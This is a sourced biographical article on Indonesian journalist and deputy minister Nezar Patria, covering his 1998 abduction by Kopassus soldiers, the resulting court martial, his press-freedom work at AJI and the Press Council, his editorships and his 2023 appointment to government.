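# The career of Nezar Patria, Indonesian journalist and deputy minister

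## Student activism, abduction and the 1999 court martial

Nezar Patria, born in Aceh on 5 October 1970, is an Indonesian journalist who joined the government as a deputy minister in July 2023. He was deputy minister at the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) on 5 December 2026, when *Wamenkomdigi Nezar* (Prayoga, 2026) reported his view that adopting technology would make Indonesia's economy more competitive. In March 1998, soldiers from Kopassus, the army's special forces, abducted Nezar and tortured him. Prabowo Subianto, the president he now serves, commanded Kopassus at the time. The ministry's official profile, *Nezar Patria* (Komdigi), covers his part in the 1990s student movement but omits the abduction.

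### Aceh, Yogyakarta and the student underground

The New Order was President Suharto's name for the government he ran from 1966 until May 1998. Indonesians voted in parliamentary elections, but a People's Consultative Assembly chose the president, and it chose Suharto seven times in a row. Under the "dual function" doctrine, the armed forces had a role in politics as well as defence. Anti-communism was the official creed. *Satu di Antara yang Tidak Ada Lagi* (Febriansyah, 2010) describes how the government imposed a single version of history in which the army protected the nation from enemies within. Until 1997, every television station had to show the same film about communist treachery each 30 September.

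Nezar told Messakh (2009), in *Nezar Patria*, that the government had taken over the student organisations and that he had learned through his activism that there was no press freedom either. He had wanted to be a journalist since junior high school, but he gave up the idea. His father, Syamsul Kahar, a veteran newspaperman who co-founded the daily *Serambi Indonesia* in Banda Aceh, had never liked it and always had some reason why his son should do something else.

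Nezar studied agriculture for a year at Syiah Kuala University in Banda Aceh, then moved to Java to study philosophy at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta. His faculty's website, Filsafat UGM, lists him as entering in 1990 and graduating in 1997. In 1992 he helped found Indonesian Students' Solidarity for Democracy (SMID), a forum for students to fight for their rights outside the co-opted organisations. SMID was allied with the People's Democratic Party (PRD), a left-wing opposition party. By 1996 Nezar was SMID's secretary-general. Coen Hussein Pontoh, a former SMID colleague, described him to Messakh as a "highly skilled theoretician and organizer who talks little".

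On 27 July 1996 a riot broke out at the Jakarta office of supporters of Megawati Sukarnoputri, the opposition politician and daughter of Indonesia's first president. The government accused the PRD of engineering it and also blamed SMID, the PRD's ally. It banned SMID, whose members went on the run and continued their work in secret. If the faculty's date is right, Nezar finished his degree during this period. By early 1998 he was sharing a flat in a cheap apartment block in Klender, East Jakarta. Mugiyanto, who ran SMID's campaigns abroad, recalled in a 2013 interview, the Asian Human Rights Commission's *Indonesia*, that the activists called the flat the "safe house".

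### The abduction of 13 March 1998

Prabowo gave Major Bambang Kristiono of Kopassus a special assignment to collect information on radical activists, according to Indoleft's *Rewarding soldiers who disappeared 98 activists vulgar, excessive* (2025), and in mid-July 1997 Kristiono and a few captains formed the unit known as the Rose Team (Tim Mawar). One captain later testified that the team was to check on the PRD and other groups that might disrupt the assembly session of March 1998, as reported in AFP's *More soldiers admit kidnapping activists* (1999). On 18 January 1998, a homemade bomb went off prematurely in a Jakarta flat. Human Rights Watch (1998) recorded that police charged two students over it and named Andi Arief, the head of SMID, as a suspect.

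The assembly re-elected Suharto on 11 March. The soldiers came to Klender two days later, after the vote they were supposedly protecting.

That afternoon Mugiyanto telephoned the flat and agreed to meet Nezar and his flatmate Aan Rusdianto, also of SMID, there in an hour. Nobody answered his knock. He let himself in and found the lights out and a computer, books and documents gone, according to his written testimony, published in abridged form in *We were tortured, democracy activist reports* (Balowski, 1998). He was about to leave with the remaining papers when about ten men arrived and took him too. He puts his arrest at around seven in the evening, so the soldiers must have seized Nezar and Aan before then.

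Accounts differ on how many men came for Nezar. He told the court that four men in plain clothes marched him and Aan downstairs, blindfolded and manacled them, and drove them away. Human Rights Watch also reported four men, but said they wore masks. In *PRD activist recalls abduction nightmare* (Dodd, 1998), Aan said that seven soldiers walked in and asked him nothing. The neighbourhood administrator remembered two men in civilian clothes upstairs and about ten more below. He testified that he saw them take only one young man, who was handcuffed and had a gun to his neck (AFP, *Witnesses fail to recognise kidnappers*, 1999).

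These versions are easier to reconcile than they look. A small party at the door with more men outside would account for most of the numbers. The administrator may well have watched the later arrest, since Mugiyanto left alone and also counted about ten men. (Mugiyanto's own memory moved a little. In 1998 he put all ten in green uniforms, in 2013 only two of them in military dress.)

Where Nezar went next is less certain. Human Rights Watch reported that all three men passed through the East Jakarta district military command. Mugiyanto described that stop in detail, but only for himself. He said his captors took him to a military office in Duren Sawit, and uniformed police then drove him to the district command, where he had to change cars and was blindfolded. AFP's report of Nezar's testimony does not include this stop, and neither does Aan's interview, in which he estimated that the whole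 drive took about 30 minutes. Nezar and Aan may have gone straight to the secret site.

The prisoners called that site "X". Mugiyanto later learned that it was the Kopassus headquarters at Cijantung, in Jakarta, and Aan believed the same. The captors stripped Mugiyanto to his underpants, beat him until he collapsed, tied his hands and feet to a bunk and gave him electric shocks to the feet and ankles. They first asked him about Nezar and Aan. He then realised both were in the building, because he could hear them screaming.

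Nezar told the court that the interrogators asked whether he knew "Mega, Gus Dur, Benny Murdani", meaning Megawati, the Muslim leader Abdurrahman Wahid and a retired military intelligence chief who had become a critic of Suharto. "Every time I answered no, I was submitted to shocks," he said. Those names suggest that the soldiers were looking for someone powerful behind the students. They questioned Mugiyanto mainly about the PRD's structure, its foreign donors and its line on East Timor and Aceh. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International's *Release Prisoners Of Conscience Now!* (1998) adds that the shocks to the three men included shocks to the genitals.

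Nezar recalled three days of interrogation, while the other two men recalled two. By Mugiyanto's account, the captors moved him on 15 March to a second building, where they questioned, photographed and filmed him for half an hour. Nezar remembered spending a whole day there. The captors then put all three men in one car, held a gun to Mugiyanto's head, and ordered the prisoners to pray and prepare a final message for their parents. The drive ended at Jakarta police headquarters.

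The police questioned the three men for about five hours and locked them in isolation cells. They accused the men of belonging to a banned organisation, connected them with the January bomb and threatened them with subversion charges, but had announced no formal charges by June. On 30 March, when Nezar had been in a police cell for two weeks, the spokesman for the armed forces, which then included the police, said publicly, "There is no kidnapping on our part." Human Rights Watch challenged this denial, pointing out that the captors had delivered the three men blindfolded to the police, so the police had to know something about who the captors were.

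During the fall of Suharto, Nezar noticed that the police were very busy. When he faintly heard *Gugur Bunga*, a song of mourning, he understood that students had died. "I felt so sad that I could not be out there with my friends," he told Messakh.

He was released in June, probably on the 6th. Balowski gives 13 June for all three men, but Mugiyanto's testimony, which Balowski printed, came out on 8 June and already describes their release after 83 days in the isolation cells. Aan also gave Dodd a figure of 83 days in police custody. Counting 83 days from 15 March gives 6 June, and 13 June can be right only if someone misdated the testimony.

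### The court martial

The number of activists abducted in 1997 and 1998 is usually given as 23. Nine returned, one was found dead and 13 remained missing. When 11 Kopassus soldiers went on trial before a military court in Jakarta in December 1998, the charges covered only the abductions of the nine survivors. The prosecutor began by arguing that the defendants had acted on their own initiative, following "calls of conscience" to protect the national interest. AFP's *Rights watchdog lashes out at court martial* (1998) reported that rights campaigners immediately objected that this theory prevented the pursuit of anyone higher up. The National Commission on Human Rights wanted the trial halted for much the same reason.

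Nezar testified on 8 January 1999. The fullest account of his testimony is AFP's *Victim testifies as military trial resumes* (1999), which misnames him first as "Neza Patria" and then as "Reza", so he could be confused with Faisol Reza, another of the nine. The witness was certainly Nezar, because the age, flatmate and date of arrest all match his, and four days later AFP's *Two torture victims refuse to testify at trial* (1999) gave the same story under his correct name.

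Nezar at first refused to testify until the military provided information on the 13 missing activists. The chief judge warned him that refusing could bring legal action, and said that news of the 13 was unlikely to surface unless he testified. Nezar then described his arrest, the shocks and his three months in police cells. Another survivor, Aan, declined to testify the following week, saying that he could not do so until he knew what had happened to the 13. The lawyer Desmond Mahesa, also a survivor, declined as well. He said that he had met three of the 13 in captivity.

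Asked whether he recognised any of the defendants, Nezar pointed to Captain Yulius Selvanus, then 36. Selvanus told the court that Nezar could not have seen him. He said he had met only Aan, who came to the door while Nezar was in the kitchen peeling an apple, and that he had used a different vehicle. His account nevertheless placed him at the door of the flat during the abduction and showed that he knew what Nezar was doing inside.

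AFP's *Three soldiers admit to kidnappings* (1999) reports that two sergeants also admitted at the court martial on 11 February that they had helped take Nezar and Aan from Klender. Five days later Captain Dadang Hendrayudha admitted interrogating all nine victims. He denied torturing anyone or questioning prisoners while they were blindfolded or handcuffed. He said he had instead covered his own face and worn a medical outfit so that they would not recognise him. Nezar, Aan and Mugiyanto gave matching accounts that contradict his, and one of them heard the other two scream.

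The court convicted all 11 men on 6 April 1999 and sentenced them to between one year and 22 months, less time served, according to AFP's *11 military men convicted for kidnapping* (1999). Kristiono received the longest term. The judge dismissed him and four captains from the army and let the other six men stay. Kontras, the missing-persons group that Nezar had joined by then, gives the sentences as 15 to 26 months in its case history, *Activists kidnapping in 1998*. The prosecutor had asked for those terms, so Kontras seems to have confused the two. Nobody was charged with torture. Pius Lustrilanang, another survivor, called the convicted men "only the operators of the kidnapping".

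Most of the dismissals did not last. Selvanus was sentenced to 20 months and lost his commission in the 1999 verdict, but *27 years of reformasi* (Muhid and Andryanto, 2025) reports that he and three other captains stayed in the army after an appeal and had risen to brigadier general's posts by 2016. He later headed an agency at the defence ministry under Prabowo and was elected governor of North Sulawesi. As president, Prabowo has given a special promotion to Untung Budiharto, a fifth captain who was convicted in 1999 and had a long career afterwards. Civil society groups quoted in *Civil Coalition condemns promotion of former Tim Mawar members to honorary ranks* (Fika, 2025) protested against the promotion.

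### Who gave the order

Kristiono told the court that he had set up the team on his own initiative. According to AFP's *Jail terms urged for soldiers* (1999), he also said that reports to his superior, Colonel Chairawan, included the team's activities. This seems inconsistent with his first claim, and the armed forces had already reached a different conclusion before the trial began.

In August 1998 an Officers' Honour Council of seven generals questioned Prabowo. Its chairman said in The Jakarta Post's *Council points finger at Prabowo* (1998) that Prabowo's superiors had told him only to "monitor" the activists, and that the decision to kidnap them came from his own interpretation of that instruction. The council's written decision, leaked during the 2014 presidential campaign, is harsher. According to The Jakarta Post's summary (2014), it found that Prabowo had intentionally misinterpreted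 a 1997 letter of assignment and illegally instructed soldiers, through Chairawan and Kristiono, to arrest and detain PRD activists. A separate Jakarta Post article (2014) adds that he reassured the Rose Team that the operation was "a direct order from on high", though the armed forces commander, General Wiranto, did not learn of it until April 1998.

Wiranto ended Prabowo's military career that August. The armed forces called the discharge honourable and let him keep his pension, but warned that he might face a tribunal if more damning evidence appeared. He never faced one. Wiranto later refused to call the discharge either "honorable" or "dishonorable", and told Antara, the state news agency, that the reason for it was Prabowo's involvement in the kidnappings.

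The council was not a court, and politics influenced it. In its introduction to an English translation of the decision, APSN (2014) notes that observers saw some council members as close to Wiranto, one of Prabowo's main rivals. Still, the council's finding fits the chain of command that Kristiono described. The press also reported in August 1998 that Prabowo had admitted to the council that he ordered the kidnappings, and Kontras repeats this in its case history.

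His side's answers do not fit together well. In 2014 his campaign team maintained that the Rose Team had acted alone. A retired general who supported him argued that the council was unlawful because a 1995 decree required a military court to come first. Asked about it in a televised debate, Prabowo said that he had done his duty as a soldier and that the rest was "up to the judgment of my superiors". The next day Agum Gumelar, who had sat on the council, said Prabowo had recently told him the order came from Suharto. The Jakarta Post's *Prabowo 'ordered by Soeharto to kidnap activists'* (2014) reports that Agum doubted this but confirmed that the leaked document was valid. Agum's account is second-hand, but if it is true, the soldiers did not act alone.

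The National Commission on Human Rights held its own inquiry in 2005 and 2006, but accounts of its findings conflict. Sufmi Dasco Ahmad, a lawyer on Prabowo's 2019 campaign, said in Tempo's *Prabowo Camp Respond to Defiance Shown by 1998 Kidnapping Victims* (2019) that the commission's report never named Prabowo as a kidnapper or as the man who gave the order. Indonesia at Melbourne, a commentary site at the University of Melbourne, states that the commission found the Kopassus team had acted on his direct orders. No judge has ruled on the dispute, because the attorney general did not take the report to court and the special human rights court that parliament recommended in 2009 was never set up. In a debate in December 2023, Prabowo said that the government was already dealing with the matter and that former foes now supported him.

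### Volunteer work for Kontras

After his release Nezar volunteered for Kontras, the Commission for Missing Persons and Victims of Violence, which the human rights campaigner Munir coordinated. He helped look for the activists who were still missing and helped set up a branch in Aceh. Kontras also followed the court martial closely. AFP's *Trial of Kopassus officers rigged* (1999) reports that Kontras accused the judge and the prosecution of steering the case away from Prabowo.

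The search for the missing was confused because some of them had been in hiding before they vanished. Acquaintances kept reporting sightings of Wiji Thukul, a poet and PRD leader, and his friends assumed that somebody was sheltering him. Febriansyah found that Thukul's wife did not report him missing to Kontras until March 2000, about two years after he disappeared. Mugiyanto searched full-time and came to lead an association of the families. Nezar returned to his old plan of becoming a journalist. He told Messakh in 2009 that he had got over the trauma of his own kidnapping but still had "a kind of bad dream" about the friends who never returned. In May 2025 all 13 were still missing.

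## Reporter, editor and press leader, 1999 to 2020

### Tempo, AJI and London

Nezar began his career at *Tempo*, a weekly newsmagazine known for investigating politicians and the police. Suharto's government had closed it in 1994, and it reappeared a few months after he fell. Accounts differ on when Nezar joined, but 1999 has better support than 2000. Sapiie (2018), in *Changing of guard at ‘The Jakarta Post’*, gives 1999, as do Komdigi's profile and the website of Nezar's old faculty. Messakh gives 2000, and so does *H.E. Mr Nezar Patria*, a speaker profile from the conference company Informa. Nezar started as a cadet reporter, so 2000 might be when he got a permanent post, but that is a guess.

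He rose to editor fairly fast. He told Messakh that he had gone through every position on the way and had never used his fame as an activist to climb. In 2003 the International Federation of Journalists gave him its Journalism for Tolerance Award for "The Razing of Jakarta", a report on the riots of May 1998. Mobs had looted and burned large parts of the capital, much of it the property of Chinese Indonesians, and more than a thousand people had died. Nezar spent that month in a police cell, so he was reconstructing events that he had not seen. (His 2002 interview with Prabowo also dates from his years at Tempo.)

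The Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI) was a response to the same closures of 1994, which also included the publications Detik and Editor. Journalists founded it that August, when one organisation still had a monopoly on representing them. AJI campaigns for press freedom, documents attacks on reporters, helps journalists set up unions at their companies and has an ethics council for its members. It had 684 members in 21 chapters by November 2005, according to The Jakarta Post's *AJI elects new president* (2005).

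AJI's congress elected Nezar secretary-general on 19 October 2003. Messakh dates Nezar's term from 2002, but the Alliance of Independent Journalists (2003) announced the result the day after the vote, so the 2003 date is correct. He focused mainly on pay and conditions. "Welfare among journalists is also still a big problem," he said, and he promised to keep campaigning for unions.

His successor took over in November 2005, and Nezar went to the London School of Economics. He almost certainly completed a master's in 2007, although Messakh credits him with a Ph.D. in international history. His faculty, the ministry and Sapiie all list a master's degree from that year, and the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Putusan Nomor 2/PUU-VII/2009* (2009), the ruling in a case that AJI brought, names him as "Nezar Patria, MSc". A doctorate by 2007 would also have been very fast, since he held office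 in Jakarta until late 2005.

### Vivanews and its owner

In London, Nezar read *The Guardian* for free on its website and never bought a copy. Reading it there convinced him that online journalism could be good. He thought Indonesian news sites sacrificed quality for speed. In May 2008, he and several Tempo colleagues founded Vivanews, a news site later called Viva.co.id. Filsafat UGM lists him as its managing editor until 2014, while Informa gives his title as "Executive Editor". By the end of his time there, he was deputy editor in chief.

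The site belonged to Aburizal Bakrie, a coal and media tycoon who was then a cabinet minister and soon became chairman of Golkar, the party through which Suharto had governed. Journalists and people in the pro-democracy movement criticised Nezar for working with him, and some saw the move as a step backwards. Their objection is understandable, since Nezar had organised students against the New Order and was now building a news outlet for a leading figure in its old party.

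Bakrie's own dealings with the press made it worse. In November 2008, *Indonesia: libel and the law* (Jardine, 2008) used him as an example of rich and powerful Indonesians who took media outlets to criminal court instead of using the press law. A few weeks later Nezar was leading AJI, which was about to challenge a criminal defamation law.

Nezar answered that he was a professional. "Wherever you go, you will always come across the problem of ownership," he told Messakh. He said journalists should therefore accept that they work in a capitalist industry whose main aim is profit, and make themselves credible enough to bargain. They should tell the owner at the start that they want independence. "I did have that guarantee," he said. But he added that owners would always want to intervene, so editors had to keep room for negotiation and warn them that meddling in the newsroom would start to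 kill their own business.

The guarantee was tested hardest in 2014, when Bakrie was running for president. Dyaksa's student thesis, *OBYEKTIVITAS PEMBERITAAN KETUA UMUM PARTAI GOLKAR ABURIZAL BAKRIE DALAM MEDIA ONLINE* (2015), analysed how Vivanews covered him on four days in early April 2014. Dyaksa chose the subject because the site's news "is always favorable for Bakrie and Golkar side". That remark shows the site's reputation, but it was the study's premise rather than something it measured, and four days of an election campaign are a small sample.

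Nieman Reports' *Who Owns the News in Indonesia?* describes better evidence, an e-mail that the whole editorial board received the same month. A few hours earlier, Vivanews had led with a routine report of a campaign stop by Joko Widodo, Bakrie's rival and the eventual winner. The e-mail was sent in the name of Bakrie's son Anindra Ardiansyah ("Ardie"), who ran the site. It called whoever had uploaded the story a "traitor" and said anyone who disagreed could resign by dawn, "before the rooster crows". Ardie denied sending the message but said he agreed with its content. Nezar resigned at once.

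The writer of that account worked for Tempo, Nezar's old magazine, and plainly admires him, but Ardie's answer concedes the important part. The episode also counts in Nezar's favour, since editors who were just following orders would not have put a rival candidate in the main headline. But the guarantee failed when the owner's interests were most at stake. By then Nezar had been at the site for six years, and his only remaining bargaining power was to walk out. In his 2009 reply to the critics, he was right that owners always want to intervene, but too hopeful about what an editor can do when they insist.

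AJI had already moved towards the critics' position. Its annual report, written under the board that followed Nezar's, listed owners who use their outlets for economic and political ends among the threats to the profession (Haryanto, 2012, *Digitalization and Social Media*).

### President of AJI, 2008 to 2011

Nezar led the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI) while he was a senior editor at Vivanews. He was almost certainly elected chairman in late 2008, although Messakh wrote in May 2009 that the election was "in January". The previous leaders had won three-year terms in November 2005, and AJI itself dates the change of board to 2008. The Constitutional Court's ruling also names Nezar as AJI's chair in a petition of 5 January 2009, for which the petitioners had authorised their lawyers on 17 December 2008. He may have formally taken office in January.

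That petition challenged Article 27(3) of the 2008 law on electronic information and transactions, known in Indonesia as the ITE law. The article made it a crime to distribute insulting or defamatory material online, punishable by up to six years in prison and a fine of one billion rupiah. AJI brought the case with two legal aid groups and three bloggers. They accepted the law as a whole. According to Andhini (2009), in *ACT ON IEC HELD BACK PRESS FREEDOM*, they objected that the article treated every kind and degree of insult as one offence, so nobody could be certain what it covered. AJI added that the official statements on its website exposed it to prosecution.

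The court rejected the petition on 5 May 2009, the day after Messakh's profile appeared. The judges held that criminal law protects a person's reputation and that the challenged article of the law restrained only arbitrary uses of free speech. AJI responded, in SEAPA's *Prison term for online defamation remains, Indonesian High Court says* (2009), that online journalists now risked heavier punishment than newspaper journalists. Since newspapers and broadcasters also published online, the threat applied to everyone. AJI wanted defamation to be a civil matter.

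The article was already being used against ordinary people. Prita Mulyasari, who had complained about a hospital by e-mail, became the best-known defendant of 2009. A civil court ordered her to pay 204 million rupiah, and supporters collected donations through Facebook. The hospital eventually dropped its lawsuit and she won the parallel criminal case, according to *Freedom of the Press 2010* (2010), a survey by the American organisation Freedom House. AJI's review of 2009, published by IFEX (2009), a network that circulates free-expression alerts, also listed a student in Bogor who got into trouble over a Facebook status.

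In February 2010 Nezar criticized a draft regulation from the communications ministry, then called Kominfo, where he would become deputy minister 13 years later. The draft required internet providers to filter and block illegal content, including pornography and anything else "violating decency". Nezar objected in the Jakarta Globe's *Press freedom watchdog slams multimedia draft regulation* (2010) that it did not define pornography or exempt the press. AJI warned of "a new era of bans and censorship". A researcher at Imparsial, a human rights group, compared the ministry to the New Order's Information Ministry.

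The ministry argued that a 30-member team would act only on public complaints and would order providers to block only what Indonesian law already banned. This persuaded few people. According to IFEX (2010), President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono said on 18 February that the draft needed more thought, and the next day the minister, Tifatul Sembiring, said he would "erase it", acknowledging that it threatened press freedom. This was the clearest win of Nezar's time at AJI. Nezar himself thought the journalists' code of ethics should be the only rule on press content, although AJI's statement accepted separate broadcasting standards for radio and television.

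He made a similar argument about television. In October 2009 the Indonesian Broadcasting Commission warned stations about live court coverage after some had aired sexually explicit testimony from a murder trial. Osman (2009), in *Broadcasting commission criticized for restricting court coverage*, quotes Nezar as saying that the commission would be breaking the law if it imposed limits on live reporting, because the 1999 press law forbids censorship. He suggested that it draw up rules with the Press Council instead. Bambang Harymurti, a member of that council, put more of the responsibility on the journalists, saying they should have known what was coming because they had received copies of the charges beforehand.

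AJI's other campaigns were mostly defensive. It opposed a state secrecy bill under which journalists could face prison or the death penalty, according to The Jakarta Post's *Secrecy bill threatens press freedom* (2009). It also sued to lift the ban on *Balibo*, an Australian film about journalists who died in East Timor, but lost in August 2010, according to Pacific Media Watch's *Court rejects AJI appeal to have Balibo film ban overturned* (2010). That October, the television station SCTV cancelled an investigation into prostitution in prisons after a request from the justice ministry. AJI accused both the government and the station's managers of interfering with the newsroom, according to Pacific Media Watch's *AJI regrets state role in blocking 'prison sex business' expose* (2010).

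Nezar's last big fight was over the intelligence bill of 2011. In May he and the heads of two other journalists' organisations signed a joint statement, published by IFEX (2011). The bill would have let the state intelligence agency hold suspects for seven days and intercept private communications without a court's consent, which would expose journalists' confidential sources. The signatories said that only law enforcement agencies such as the police should detain people. Nezar had experienced detention outside the law when he was abducted in 1998, but the statement contained only legal arguments.

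Parliament then revised the bill's powers of arrest and interception. The Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI) called the changes "far from sufficient" in *AJI's Stance on Intelligence Draft Bill* (2011), which Nezar signed on 10 October. AJI was now most worried about the penalty of up to ten years in prison for revealing an "intelligence secret", because the bill defined such secrets so loosely that officials could use it against investigative reporters. Parliament passed the bill anyway, and according to IFEX, the new law still allowed interception without a court's prior approval.

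### Violence and legal pressure

These campaigns reflected Nezar's view that threats of violence, common in the first years after Suharto fell, were becoming rarer, while "the systematic effort by the powerful to reduce press freedom is increasing", as he told Messakh in 2009.

AJI's totals seem to support the first half. It recorded 75 cases in 2007 and 60 in 2008, according to *Freedom of the Press 2009* (2009), and Nezar announced 40 for 2009. But AJI's definition of violence included threats, censorship and lawsuits. Physical attacks fell only from 21 in 2008 to 20 in 2009, and the figures in The Jakarta Post's *Violence against journalists drops by 30 percent* (2009) also include the murder of a reporter in Bali, after a year with no murders. So most of the decline was in other categories.

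AJI's next count was worse for his theory. It documented 40 cases from August 2009 to August 2010, up from 38 in the previous 12 months. Pacific Media Watch's *AJI Finds 40 Cases Of Violence Against Media* (2010) lists 12 assaults, eight cases of threats and intimidation, six of censorship, five of legal action and a few others. AJI named hostile mass organisations as the leading enemy of press freedom that year. These groups, such as the Islamic Defenders Front, acted in the street and had little to do with courts or parliament.

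But a tally of incidents is a poor measure of the second half of his claim, because a single law can frighten thousands of journalists without producing a case. There were many new laws. Those passed in 2008 alone included the ITE law, a vaguely worded pornography law under which journalists could go to jail, and a freedom of information law that punished anyone who "misuses" information. In its review of that year, published by IFEX, AJI asked the government and parliament to stop passing laws that controlled the press. Nezar was right that legal pressure was growing, but it was adding to the violence, and the evidence that it was replacing the violence is weak.

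### The Press Council

The Press Council (Dewan Pers) is the independent nine-member body that handles complaints about the press. A person with a grievance against a news outlet first has a right of reply under the press law. If the outlet does not honour it, the complaint goes to the council, which is meant to keep such disputes away from the police and the criminal courts. As Nieman Reports points out, the council works only if all sides agree to comply.

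Published accounts give different dates for Nezar's time on the Press Council (Dewan Pers). The Jakarta Post's *'Post' welcomes new chief editor* (2018) has him serving from 2013 through 2016, while the ministry gives March 2016 to June 2019. He seems to have served both terms in a row, as his faculty lists them. Nieman Reports confirms the first by calling him a member in 2014. The second fits the council's calendar, although the ministry's end date looks slightly late because the council's *Etika Edisi Mei 2019* (2019) reports that the outgoing chairman handed over on 21 May. Oddly, Nezar's own newspaper described him as a former member in January 2018, when he was apparently halfway through his second term.

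His experience at Vivanews clearly affected what he wanted from the council. In 2014 it received many reports that Bakrie and another media owner, Hary Tanoesoedibjo, were interfering in their newsrooms. Tanoesoedibjo was running for vice-president, and his company had told employees to attend a rally for his party. The council responded with what Nieman Reports calls "several weak statements" urging everyone to remain independent. Nezar went further and called for the press law to be revised, with clearer rules on media monopolies and cross-ownership. "There are many good journalists who cannot do anything because of the pressure," he said.

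His position had changed considerably since 2009, when he expected credible journalists to negotiate their own independence. An article in the press law already guaranteed newsroom independence, but nobody enforced it.

In his second term he represented journalists on the council and chaired its department for foreign and inter-institutional relations, according to Informa. There is less evidence of what he personally did there. The council as a whole was arguing over its policy of verifying press companies. Dewan Pers' *Etika Edisi Maret 2018* (2018) defends the policy against critics who said the press law allowed the council only to record which companies existed. The council also told journalists who stood for office or joined a campaign team to take leave or resign. Its chairman explained this rule in Dewan Pers' *Etika Edisi April 2018* (2018) as a way to avoid conflicts of interest.

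### CNN Indonesia and The Jakarta Post

After leaving Vivanews in 2014, Nezar became deputy chief editor of CNN Indonesia's news website and stayed for about a year. His faculty's page lists him there until 2016, but also lists him at The Jakarta Post, the country's largest English-language daily, from 2015. The Post also says he joined that year.

He joined as head of its online department, not as chief editor. The ministry and the faculty both give his editorship as 2015 to 2020, but the paper's own list of editors has Meidyatama Suryodiningrat in the post from 2010 to 2016, then Endy Bayuni as interim editor until Nezar took over on 1 February 2018. Informa also dates the editorship from 2018. The ministry probably merged his two jobs at the Post, overstating his time as chief editor by about three years.

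He was the paper's sixth chief editor since it began in 1983. Sapiie thought the choice could signal a more aggressive push online, as Nezar had spent the previous three years expanding the website. Nezar tried to reassure the print side. "Print media has always been in my blood," he said, citing his father's work as a newspaperman in Aceh. He said the Post would shift gradually to multimedia without giving up the newspaper, and that it had to keep its standards high because foreigners relied on it to learn about Indonesia. He left in 2020 to become a director of the state postal company.

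## State companies and Joko Widodo's government, 2020 to 2024

### From the newsroom to the postal company

On 23 September 2020, Erick Thohir, the minister of state-owned enterprises, appointed Nezar to the board of PT Pos Indonesia, the state postal company, where he was director of institutional affairs until April 2022. Nurbaiti (2020), in *'The Jakarta Post' chief editor Nezar Patria appointed director at Pos Indonesia*, quotes him as wanting "a new challenge in the bigger ecosystem of digital industry". He described the job as building relationships with partners, speeding up the company's digital and business transformation, and supporting other departments' innovations. His brief seems to have been wider than his title, since VOI's *Exclusive, Deputy Minister Of Communication And Information Nezar Patria* (2024), an interview on an Indonesian news site, lists his areas as government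 affairs, business development and IT. The new president director came from the digital business of Telkom, the state telecoms company, which makes the appointment of Nezar, who had run a newspaper's website, less surprising.

The ministry's decree barred the postal company's directors from holding other positions, and Nezar handed over The Jakarta Post on 1 October. Yet in November 2021 he also became president commissioner of PT Dapensi Trio Usaha, according to VOI's *Nezar Patria's Wealth To Be Inaugurated As Deputy Minister Of Communication* (2023), and he stayed until June 2022. The two jobs overlapped by about five months. ANTARA (2023) describes Dapensi only as a private company, which does not settle whether the ban covered it. (ANTARA also has him starting there on "November 31", so the exact day is uncertain.)

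An Indonesian company has two boards. The directors run the business, and the commissioners, led by a president commissioner, supervise and advise them. Under the commissioners' charter at the state pawnbroker, PT Pegadaian (2024), they act as a group, review decisions before and after the directors make them, and may not take part in operational decisions. Commissioners of state companies must also keep the ministry informed. Arya Sinulingga, another of Thohir's aides, said in ANTARA's *Komisaris bertugas untuk awasi perusahaan BUMN* that the ministry assigned commissioners to report financial wrongdoing, and gave the corruption cases at the insurer Jiwasraya and the airline Garuda as examples.

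Nezar was one of the commissioners who signed the Pegadaian charter on 10 October 2024, when he had been a deputy minister for 15 months. ANTARA and VOI did not mention his seat as a commissioner in the career outlines they printed when he was sworn in. Zonebourse, a financial data site, says he had held it since 25 April 2022, the day he left the postal company. That date is plausible, but no better source confirms it.

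He signed as an "independent" commissioner, which the charter defines as someone without financial, management, shareholding or family ties to the other commissioners, the directors or the controlling shareholder that could affect his independence. The definition does not mention government jobs, so Nezar may well have met it. But he worked first for the minister in charge of state companies and then for the president, so he was hardly independent of the state. According to VOI's *Pegadaian Officially Reshuffles Directors And Commissioners, Damar Latri Setiawan Remains President Director*, he kept the seat until July 2025, by which time he was also acting president commissioner. That month, The Jakarta Post's *Deputy ministers' double jobs risk govt's performance* (2025) reported that the appointment of dozens of deputy ministers as commissioners had revived questions about conflicts of interest.

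From 7 June 2022 to 17 July 2023, Nezar was Thohir's special staff for communication, one of the minister's own advisers. VOI's *Four Special Staff Of Erick Thohir At The Ministry Of BUMN* (2019) reports that when Thohir appointed four special staff that year, he said they would help him professionally without overlapping with the ministry's existing officials. The public record contains very little about what Nezar did in the job. While handling the minister's communications, he was also on the ethics council of the Indonesian Cyber Media Association, and VOI described him as still a member in July 2023. He received two MBAs in 2022, from Bandung and Penang, according to Komdigi's *Profil Wakil Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika*.

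(ANTARA's career outline has Nezar at another magazine, *DR*, from 1999 to 2000 and only then at *Tempo*, which makes 2000 the likelier date for his start there after all.)

### The reshuffle of July 2023

On 17 July 2023 President Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, swore in a new communications minister and five deputy ministers, including Nezar, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *President Jokowi Appoints New Communications Minister, Five Deputy Ministers* (2023). The previous minister, Johnny Plate, was on trial over a project to build 4G mobile towers. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Unusual Cabinet reshuffle* (2023) reports that investigators put the state's loss at 8.1 trillion rupiah, or about $540 million. Plate's successor, Budi Arie Setiadi, chaired Projo, the president's most influential group of volunteer supporters. Nezar's post was new at the ministry, according to The Jakarta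 Post's *Cabinet reshuffle* (2023).

Widodo said that Nezar had "lots of experience in the media", citing his editorship and his time at the Press Council. He expected this experience, along with Nezar's work at the state enterprises ministry, to help Budi Arie. The Jakarta Post wrote in its editorial that the president also wanted Nezar to work on the country's data sovereignty, meaning national control over data, in the age of artificial intelligence.

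Critics thought that Widodo was rewarding his supporters and preparing for life after the presidency, which he had to leave in October 2024. The harshest was Hendardi, chair of the human rights group Setara Institute. In CNN Indonesia's *Jokowi accused of using reshuffle to bolster his and family's political interests* (2023), he complained that the president had picked a minister, Budi Arie, with "no capacity or track record" in the field. But Hendardi also called the appointees in general "Jokowi's people", and Nezar's old newspaper called them "all the President's men".

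Fulcrum's *Jokowi's (Worst) Reshuffle* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, is more useful because it separates the two complaints. One of its two writers had been Widodo's deputy chief of staff until 2019. They wrote that most of the appointees lacked the expertise for their new jobs, "except for Nezar Patria", but they also listed him as a "Jokowi supporter" and described everyone who gained a ministerial or deputy post as a long-time loyalist.

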